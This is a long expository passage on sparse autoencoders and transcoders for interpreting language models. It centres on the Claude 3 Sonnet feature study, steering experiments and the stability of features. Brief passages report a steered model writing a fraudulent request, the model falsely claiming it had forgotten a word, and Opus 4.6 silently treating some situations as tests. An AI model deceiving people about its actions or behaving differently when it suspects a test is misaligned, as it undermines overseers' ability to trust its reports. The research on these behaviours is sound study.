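Here x is the MLP's input vector and MLP(x) is its output. McDougall and colleagues explain why transcoders make a computation easier to trace. With the attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is linear, so researchers can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed. *Skip transcoders* add a linear path from input to output, and the features account for the rest. *Cross-layer transcoders* handle many layers together, since a single feature may be spread over several of them.

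Transcoders approximate computations, so they might help to show whether a model uses a structure that researchers have found in it. But a transcoder learns only to match the MLP's outputs, and it might do so by a different method from the MLP's, as Program B does with Program A. Its features are best treated as a hypothesis about how the layer works, which researchers can test by intervening on the real model.

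### From image patches to whole families of models

The basic idea is much older than language models. Gao and colleagues trace it to 1993, when Mallat and Zhang described signals as sums of a few entries from a dictionary with more entries than the signal has dimensions. In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary from data instead of choosing it by hand. Researchers later combined this with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, notes that early SAEs trained directly on images found features such as edges. Makhzani and Frey proposed the TopK rule in 2013.

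Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders and related methods to language models around 2021. The work attracted wide attention in the autumn of 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a study by Bricken and colleagues appeared within weeks of each other. The largest dictionary in Bricken and colleagues' study had 131,072 features, for a one-layer model. By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had a dictionary of about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, 256 times as many. Gao and colleagues published one for GPT-4 in June.

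Independent researchers need SAEs for models with public weights. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. It includes transcoders and JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that the SAEs use Matryoshka training. The widest dictionaries are much smaller than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, but anyone can download them and check a claim about a particular feature. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues say that they have nevertheless "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". They are more interested in using the existing tools to trace computations and debug strange behaviour than in designing new kinds of SAE.

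## What the features of Claude 3 Sonnet show

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet's features in May 2024, when it was one of Anthropic's current chatbot models. Anthropic has since replaced the model several times, and the version of the study it released as a preprint in May 2026 still describes Claude 3 Sonnet. The study remains the best-known attempt to find out what a commercial model represents without deciding in advance which concepts to look for.

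### One layer and three dictionaries

The researchers recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. At that point the stream contains the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so a concept built up across several layers can appear as one direction. If later layers add more to the concept, the feature will be incomplete.

They trained three SAEs on these activations, using ordinary text without images or chatbot conversations:

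| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

An average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and all three reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Explained variance works like the R² in the Llama 2 experiments, so the dictionaries may leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

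### The Golden Gate Bridge

One feature in the largest dictionary is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this label, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fitted about 1,000 examples of text that activated the feature, from 0 (unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The examples with strong activations all fitted the label well. Those with weaker activations included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

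"Scaling Monosemanticity" offers several explanations for the weaker matches. The model might use weak activation to mark something as related to the bridge, the SAE might separate neighbouring concepts badly, or overlapping directions might interfere with one another. These explanations have different implications for what the model represents, and the ratings can't distinguish between them.

The same feature responds to descriptions of the bridge in other languages. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every case, the bridge feature was, on average, the most strongly active feature in the dictionary.

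The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images. Some features are active on almost any picture, so Templeton and colleagues set aside those that were also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The next two were active on descriptions of things in San Francisco and on the city's phone numbers. The bridge feature therefore detects more than the English words "Golden Gate Bridge".

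These tests mostly show that the bridge is present when the feature is active. It is harder to show that the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, because that requires a fair sample of text about the bridge. The researchers treat the Wikipedia sentences as only a basic check.

Other features are active alongside the Golden Gate Bridge feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. So the model's activation at that word carries information about both the wording and the thing it names.

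### Errors and additions in computer code

Templeton and colleagues looked for more sophisticated features in computer code, where correctness can be defined exactly. They wrote a short Python function to add two inputs, `left` and `right`, but misspelled `right` as `rihgt` in the calculation. A feature in the smallest dictionary was active almost continuously on the misspelled name.

The researchers ruled out that this was a feature for Python, for typing mistakes or for that particular string of letters. The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but inactive when the same misspelling appeared in English directions to "turn rihgt". It was active on correctly spelled code that divides by zero, adds a string to a number or asks for a message to be repeated −1 times. "Errors in code" is a good description of what activates the feature, though the researchers suspect that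 the model has many other features for particular kinds of error.

Another feature is active on the names of functions that add. Its most interesting property is that the name itself doesn't matter. The researchers tested it on programs that use a function called `bar`:

| What `bar` does | Addition feature on `bar` |
|---|---|
| Adds its inputs | Active |
| Multiplies its inputs | Inactive |
| Calls `foo`, which adds | Active |
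| Calls `goo`, which multiplies, although `foo` in the same program adds | Inactive |

In the third program, the definition of `bar` has no plus sign, so the model has to get the information from the definition of `foo`. The fourth program has an earlier plus sign, but it is in a function that `bar` doesn't use. A feature that detected nearby plus signs would get at least one of these wrong.

This is much closer to tracking Ann's keys than the bridge feature is. What `bar` does depends on the program, so the model can't have stored it in its weights. But the evidence comes from a few programs that the researchers chose by hand, with only one step from `bar` to the function it calls. They don't report how often the feature is right on programs with longer chains of calls, or on programs that redefine `foo` halfway through.

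### Turning the features up and down

The researchers steered the model by fixing, or *clamping*, a feature at a chosen strength for every token. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it left, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and put the error back. The result is

new activation = old activation + (chosen strength − actual strength) × direction of the feature

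Steering adds the SAE's reconstruction error back into the model's activations, so the model keeps the information that the SAE did not reconstruct. Steering can therefore work even when the reconstruction is rather poor.

They gave each strength as a multiple of the highest value they had observed for that feature:

| Feature | Strength | Prompt | Usual output | Output after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
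| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | A question about the model's physical form | It is an AI model and has none | It is the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Code error | 3 | A correct program that adds 1 and 2 | A normal result | An invented error message |
| Code error | −5 | The same program with the misspelled name | An error message | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | A program that multiplies 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 |

The public could try the first of these for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the steered model recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The toll and the fog suggest that the feature brings in some of what the model has learned about the bridge, as well as making the bridge's name more likely. But strong word associations could produce the same answers,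 so these examples are fairly weak evidence for this.

The code error results could mean that the feature represents the presence of a bug, or just that it makes error messages more likely. In the second case, suppressing it would leave the number 3 as the obvious output. But when the researchers added a marker for a new line of code to the end of the prompt and suppressed the feature, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, which favours the first explanation. They warn that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

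Steering the addition feature gives the most convincing result. The model wrote 3 before it wrote any explanation, so it wasn't following its own statement that the function adds. It then explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, although the code was `x * y`. As with interchange interventions, the hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer, and the model gave it. The researchers also estimated that the feature was among the ten that contributed most when the model worked through a program that did add. Still, one sum with two small numbers is very limited evidence.

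All these strengths are outside the range that the features reach on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues report that going outside this range is typically necessary to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features usually act together, while steering changes only one. Setting a feature to 100 times its highest observed strength typically makes the model produce nonsense, such as the same token over and over. Even at ten times the maximum, the resulting activation is one the model couldn't have produced itself, unlike an activation copied from another prompt, so the effect may differ from what the feature does in normal use.

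### A map of features

Nobody can inspect millions of features, so the researchers looked at which ones lie near each other. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity of the features' directions, then drew two-dimensional feature maps that place features with similar directions near one another.

A flat picture of a space with thousands of dimensions has to distort it. Suppose that four features all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other. For directions of length 1,

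distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

so every pair is exactly 1 apart. On paper, three of them can go at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. There is nowhere to put the fourth. In the middle of the triangle it would be only 0.58 from each of the others, and it would look like a central concept that links the other three, although it has no such position in the original space.

The researchers drew the map with UMAP, a method that mainly tries to keep close neighbours together. Clusters on such a map are usually worth investigating, but the gaps between them mean much less, and the map's directions mean nothing in themselves. Checking whether two features are close requires their cosine similarity.

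Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz, the island with the former prison, and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Anthropic also lists nearby features for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake, California's governor Gavin Newsom and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

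The feature map shows which concepts are related. Solano County is geographically close to San Francisco, but on the feature map it belongs to the same outer group as Yosemite, which is hours away by road. The map also includes a film and a governor, which wouldn't appear on a street map. Travel writing about San Francisco mentions Alcatraz far more often than Solano County, so statistics of text might produce much the same neighbourhood. The feature map doesn't give us a reason to think that the model represents where these places are. The probes on Llama 2 provide better evidence of that, because they tested positions.

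The neighbourhood of an immunology feature is more complex. One cluster covers people with weakened immune systems. In one direction from it, the features represent particular diseases such as flu, then immune responses, then organs. In another, they represent antibodies and then techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for immunity in the legal and social sense is well apart from all of these.

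Legal immunity shares little with medical immunity beyond the word and a general idea of protection, and either could explain why the cluster appears in this neighbourhood. A test in a language that uses unrelated words for the two kinds of immunity could show which, but the researchers don't report one.

Features for abstract concepts also sit near features for related concepts. The researchers looked near a feature for inner conflict and found a region for balancing trade-offs next to one for opposing principles and legal conflicts. Features for guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle were some distance away. Anthropic reasonably concludes that the model's organisation of concepts matches human ideas of similarity at least somewhat. It also suggests that this might explain why Claude is good at analogies and metaphors, but none of the experiments tested that.

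### One San Francisco or eleven

The smallest dictionary has one San Francisco feature. The dictionary of 4 million features has two in its place, and the largest has eleven, all more specific and pointing in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this in their one-layer model and named it *feature splitting*.

Splitting one feature into several more specific ones can reduce an SAE's reconstruction error without having more features active at once. If a single feature covers all of San Francisco, text about Alcatraz and text about the Presidio get the same direction, and the reconstruction misses whatever distinguishes them. A larger dictionary can give each place its own direction.

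The split into eleven roughly matches the growth in live features, from about 1 million to 12 million. One city is far too small a sample to establish a rule, but it suggests that the number of San Francisco features depends heavily on the total number of features available. We therefore can't determine how many concepts of San Francisco the model has by counting features.

Larger dictionaries add new features as well as splitting existing ones. The two larger dictionaries contain a group of earthquake features near those for San Francisco, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing like them in the same neighbourhood of the smallest, which has 1 million features. From that dictionary alone, they might have concluded that the model doesn't connect the city with earthquakes.

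### Which concepts get a feature

When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet listed all 32 London boroughs, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

Their method for finding the feature for a concept had three steps:

1. Give the model a short prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record the five strongest features on the last token.
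2. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write a description of what activates each of those five features.
3. Have a person judge whether any description specifically picks out the concept.

The description "mid-20th century physicists" would fail for Feynman, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass. The 60% figure therefore depends on a few choices, since a borough feature that ranked sixth or had a vague description would not count.

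The best predictor of whether a concept has a feature is how often people write about it. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements that were mentioned often almost always had features, while those mentioned rarely mostly didn't.

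The pattern was surprisingly regular. For each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below

1 / number of live features

For the largest dictionary, that means a concept that appears a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. If 65% of the features died again, the dictionary would need nearly three billion features in total.

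The rule applies only to what the SAE finds. Claude 3 Sonnet clearly has information about the boroughs that have no features. That information might be in the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, or in combinations of other features. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. A missing feature is therefore very weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

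The researchers also don't know whether a borough's frequency matters in the model's training data or in the SAEs' training data. The two datasets were very similar, so a borough that was rare in one was rare in the other. Training another SAE on text about London would help to separate the two effects. If features for the missing boroughs then appeared, their absence would have been due to the original SAEs' training data.

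### What the researchers warned against

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that their count of features is too low by orders of magnitude, even for the one layer they studied. They expect that using their method to find all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training Claude 3 Sonnet did. They don't know how many features there are or how they would recognise a complete set, and they question whether "all the features" is the right way to think about it.

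A deeper problem is that nobody has a known correct set of features to compare a dictionary with. The researchers train the dictionary to reconstruct the model's activations accurately with few active features, and they can measure very precisely how well it does this. But they want a faithful account of what the model computes, and there is no agreed measure of that. They also hadn't rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering a model.

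The researchers traced how the model combines features for a few prompts. One of these, which they admit was somewhat cherry-picked, requires the model to work out which state the basketball player Kobe Bryant played in.

The researchers were most cautious about features that sound alarming. They found features for scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy and AI systems that turn against people, and steering with some of these produced matching behaviour. When they set the scam feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model wrote a fraudulent request for $1,000,000 that it would normally have refused. This shows that the model can produce such text, which is unsurprising given what people have written on the internet, but not that it is inclined to. The researchers distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

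Questions such as "How do you feel?" raise the same problem. The researchers looked for features that were active when someone asked the model about itself but not when someone asked about the weather. They found features for ghosts and souls, for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and for people who say they are fine without meaning it. These features are not necessarily evidence that the model has feelings or intends harm, because a model has to represent emotions even to deny having them, and it may draw on stories about harmful AI when it describes itself as harmless.

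When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so, though the word was still in the text it was processing. When they raised the inner conflict feature to twice its maximum, the model repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The experiment shows only that a direction active on text about dilemmas can also change whether the model admits to something. It doesn't show that the model was struggling with its conscience, as the label "inner conflict" may suggest.

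### Features in newer models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the study, but they can do similar work on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists dictionaries for models including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In October 2025, Anthropic reported on features that respond to the same concept in formats that differ more than languages do. In models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, these features are active on eyes in prose, in *ASCII art*, which is made of typed characters, and in *SVG*, a format that describes a picture in code. An SVG circle, for example, is a line of code with numbers for its centre and radius. The researchers removed every comment that might have revealed what the pictures showed.

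The eye feature's activity depends on context. An @ sign activates it after lines of characters that form the top of a head, but not on its own. A small circle in SVG activates it only after a larger circle that could be a face. When the researchers moved the code for the mouth and tail in a drawing of a dog away from the code for the eyes, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's red collar. This suggests that the model interprets each shape by its relation to the shapes before it, sometimes wrongly.

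In code for a dog drawn by a person, the nose feature became active only when the researchers moved the code for the nose after the code for the eyes. That move changed the order of the text, and a model that reads only forwards can't use a face that comes later. The researchers leave open how much the feature depends on closeness in the code and how much on closeness in the picture. If closeness in the picture matters, that would be very interesting, because the model would be working out the arrangement of a picture from a list of numbers. Changing only the coordinates and keeping the lines in the same order would be a good way to test this.

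Steering also worked on drawings. The researchers asked the version of Sonnet 4.5 without chatbot training to draw a picture similar to a smiling face. When they turned down a feature that makes the word "smile" more likely, the mouth became a straight line, then a frown. Turning up a feature for the word "cat" added ears and whiskers. The code for the drawings contains neither word, so the features affect something more general than word choice. Features that promote a word in the output steered the drawings better than features that are active when the word appears in the input. This matters because most feature labels describe only the input. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

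In 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with that feature will work. It also found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model writes, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research.

### Sentences and neurons instead of features

Other work replaces the dictionary with descriptions in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. They applied this method to three Claude models up to Opus 4.6. In pre-release testing of Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some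 situations as tests without mentioning this in its output.

A sentence can name any borough of London, so this method doesn't need a separate entry for every concept. But its training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and doesn't directly reward true ones. A fluent sentence may also be more persuasive than a numbered feature with a list of examples. The researchers checked their main cases with independent methods, which seems essential.

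Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain a model fully in terms of its components and their interactions. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, it now concentrates more on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic reported on a new variant in June 2026.

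Researchers have also returned to studying single neurons, which SAEs were meant to improve on. Templeton and colleagues had compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features much easier to describe. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. These results were strong evidence that SAEs find something individual neurons don't show.

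Later results weaken the readability part of this case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which means roughly that explaining a computation takes no more neurons than features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described briefly and that their activity is predictable.

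*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests why neurons had looked so confusing. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is consistent even though the inputs that activate it look like a meaningless mixture. Neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. The 2024 comparison judged neurons by what activates them, not by what they add, so both findings can be right.

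## Whether the features are the model's own concepts

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction that one SAE learned to use in reconstructing Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. This does not establish that the model itself has a concept of the bridge and stores it along that direction. That claim would be more believable if a second SAE, trained on the same activations, learned the same direction. Finding equally good features in an untrained network would make it less believable. Researchers have tried both experiments, with mixed results.

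### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's training loss doesn't always single out one dictionary. Suppose that an activation consists of a direction d at strength 1. One feature pointing along d can rebuild it at strength 1.0, and so can two identical features at strength 0.5 each:

1.0 × d = 0.5 × d + 0.5 × d

The L1 penalty is also the same, because it depends only on the sum of the strengths. Counting features would therefore give one concept in the first dictionary and two in the second, although both dictionaries describe the model equally well.

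Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much dictionaries vary between training runs. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder weights and its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

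The dictionaries agreed more after longer training but less when they were larger, so we can't expect the differences to disappear as SAEs grow. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single training run therefore misses some features that look as sensible as the ones it finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

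Duplicate features are probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because SAEs with an L1 penalty, which doesn't discourage duplicates, agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Two SAEs may instead find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. The earlier example used three directions in a plane, A, B and C, 120° apart. Any point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. The same is true of the opposite directions, −A, −B and −C. But the best match for A in the second set has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the 0.7 standard the two dictionaries would share no features, even though they cover the same plane.

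In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in a real model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the researchers compared only the features' directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The directions in this unstable group changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same part of activation space each time.

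The unstable features also had less effect on GPT-2. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

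This is a good reply to the objection for single features, but not for whole dictionaries. A feature that appears in 95 out of 95 runs is unlikely to be an accident of one SAE's starting weights. A claim about a particular feature is therefore much stronger if the researchers report how often the feature reappears across runs.

Changes to training can also improve agreement, though they sometimes leave far fewer features alive. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a very small model, Pythia-70M. By a strict standard, the share of live features that reappeared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. By those figures, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about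 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that another training method, GBA, also gives more consistent features than TopK.

### What the reconstruction misses

Even a dictionary that came out the same every time could leave things out. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet may leave up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained, and the results for GPT-4 suggest that what an SAE leaves out matters to the model's predictions. The remainder might contain rare concepts, structures that don't suit an SAE, or noise. It is hard to tell which, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts to check against.

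Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 present at once. The most common directions appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They gave each SAE a dictionary of the right size and set it to use the right number of features.

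All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (a version of TopK that shares its limit across a batch of inputs) recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

An SAE can explain much of the variance with few correct features because, with frequencies spread in this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. Learning those features and approximating the rest greatly reduces the SAE's error. If real activations are similar, the unexplained remainder could contain most of a model's concepts by number, even though it is the smaller part of the variance. That would fit the absence of features for some London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries.

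However, the artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect. When features have random directions, the typical interference in a reading is roughly

√(number of active features / number of dimensions)

as a fraction of one feature's strength. That is about 0.45 in this experiment. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26 with 160 active features. Korznikov and colleagues think that more realistic data would only be more difficult, because real features are correlated. Both effects are plausible, so the 7% to 9% shouldn't be read as an estimate for a real language model.

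### A board that isn't sparse

Researchers can run a similar check on Othello-GPT, a trained network, because they know it uses an internal board. But Aizi reported in 2024 that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board features. The 180 features presumably represent three states for each of the 60 squares that start empty.

This failure is serious, but it has a likely explanation. On every turn, each of the 64 squares is in exactly one of three states, so a third of the possible board features are present at once, whereas only a tiny fraction of Claude 3 Sonnet's features are active on a typical token. Because training rewards an SAE for using few features, it may do better with one feature for each common arrangement of discs than with one for each square, and it can then miss a structure that the network clearly uses.

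Anthropic has cited research on a network trained on Othello games as an argument for unsupervised methods such as SAEs. The researchers who first probed the network assumed that it represents discs as black or white, which an SAE doesn't require. But an SAE relies on few features being present at a time, which isn't the case on an Othello board.

The same problem could arise wherever a model keeps track of a whole situation. In a story about a room with twenty objects, every object always has a location, so a model that recorded all the locations at once would have at least twenty facts active together. An SAE might compress them into something that no longer looks like a record of the room.

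SAEs do better on board games than the Othello result alone suggests. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from ones with random weights, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). So the structure found in the chess models seems to come from what the network learned and not just from the SAE. Heap and colleagues did not find the same difference for ordinary text.

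### Readable features from random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They scored each sampled feature's description by having a second language model use it to judge whether the highlighted words in new examples were the ones that activated the feature.

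For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores fell almost to chance, so the overlap wasn't due to the test giving everything a high score.

A likely explanation is that text is sparse before any network processes it. Any particular word is rare, and a network with random weights still passes on information about which word it received. A feature that is active only on "serendipitous" is easy to describe and reflects information in the activations, but the network didn't have to learn anything for that information to be there.

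Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features from later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The objection therefore does little to undermine the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because nothing in a network with random weights would make it treat the bridge's English name, its Korean name and a photograph of it alike. The objection is much more damaging to claims that a dictionary is good because its features have high *average* scores.

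Korznikov and colleagues made a similar comparison, but left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed every feature's direction at its random starting value and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the random encoder weights instead. In the third and least restrictive, which they call *soft-frozen*, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

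They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. One test asked how well a single feature could detect a concept such as positive sentiment. Another used features to edit facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the researchers' main results for the baselines:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
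| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results look devastating for SAEs, but the baseline with 0.79 explained variance is the soft-frozen one, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

0.8 × random start + 0.6 × learned part

since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A learned part of 0.6 is therefore a large move towards something useful.

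When the researchers froze the directions or the encoder completely, explained variance fell to about 0.6, and so did the scores for editing facts. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. Freezing the directions reduced the accuracy of the descriptions less, which isn't surprising because the descriptions concern when a feature is active, and that depends on the encoder.

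Still, an SAE with completely random directions detected concepts as well as an ordinary one at one setting, where both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the standard tests, not a verdict on SAEs. That seems right, because their soft-frozen baseline scored well with mostly random directions.

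### Labels that fit too loosely

Researchers can be wrong about what a feature represents even if it reappears in every run and depends on training. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They found interpretable features and steered the model with them, but whether the steering worked depended on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes.

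The usual labels describe only what activates a feature, so Ronge and colleagues also want evidence of its effect on the output. Under the criterion they adopt, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it stops the network from solving sums.

This standard is demanding. The evidence for the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is of the right kind, but it comes from a few hand-picked programs, which are far too few to show what happens "each time".

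Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with each of 300 randomly chosen features and asked GPT-5.1 whether the text had moved closer to the concept in the feature's description. It had in only 6.3% of cases. Features with more accurate descriptions were hardly more likely to work, with a correlation of 0.06. With the penalty on weights, the success rate rose to 13.0% and the correlation to 0.14. Pythia-70M writes poorly, and the researchers used the same steering strength for every feature, so the results would probably improve with a better model and better-chosen strengths. Still, their random sample is a useful contrast to the successful examples that researchers usually publish.

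Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they had to assume that similar models learn similar features. Fragile steering in an 8-billion-weight Llama model doesn't prove that the same features would be fragile in Claude. More importantly, a feature with the wrong label may still represent a concept. If a feature labelled "coffee" is active on coffins because both words begin with "coff", the label is wrong, but the model might well use the feature to keep track of spelling. The feature could then be the model's own concept, though not the one we expected.

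### Which method steers best

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which tests how well different methods make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. A typical task might be to write a poem that includes baseball. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

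score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A poem that gets 2 for fluency, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for only partly including baseball scores 1.5 overall. A poem that leaves baseball out scores zero, however good it is otherwise. A method must therefore steer strongly enough to bring in the concept without ruining the text.

Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any method of altering the model.

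Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the fault lay mainly in how researchers had chosen and labelled the features. They used posts that users had tagged by topic on eleven Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects from cooking to physics. For each tag, they looked for a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature.

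With these features, SAEs scored about as well on several forums as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but below prompting. On the concept score alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead used 100 random features with their existing labels, they got roughly the same poor results as Wu and colleagues.

Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that this is only a partial rebuttal. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can produce it, whereas they started with a dictionary of about 131,000 features and looked for concepts that it happened to represent well. They also required at least 50 posts for each tag, which favours common topics. Tuning the strength for each feature gave SAEs another advantage. Someone who needs to steer towards a rare concept may find no suitable feature.

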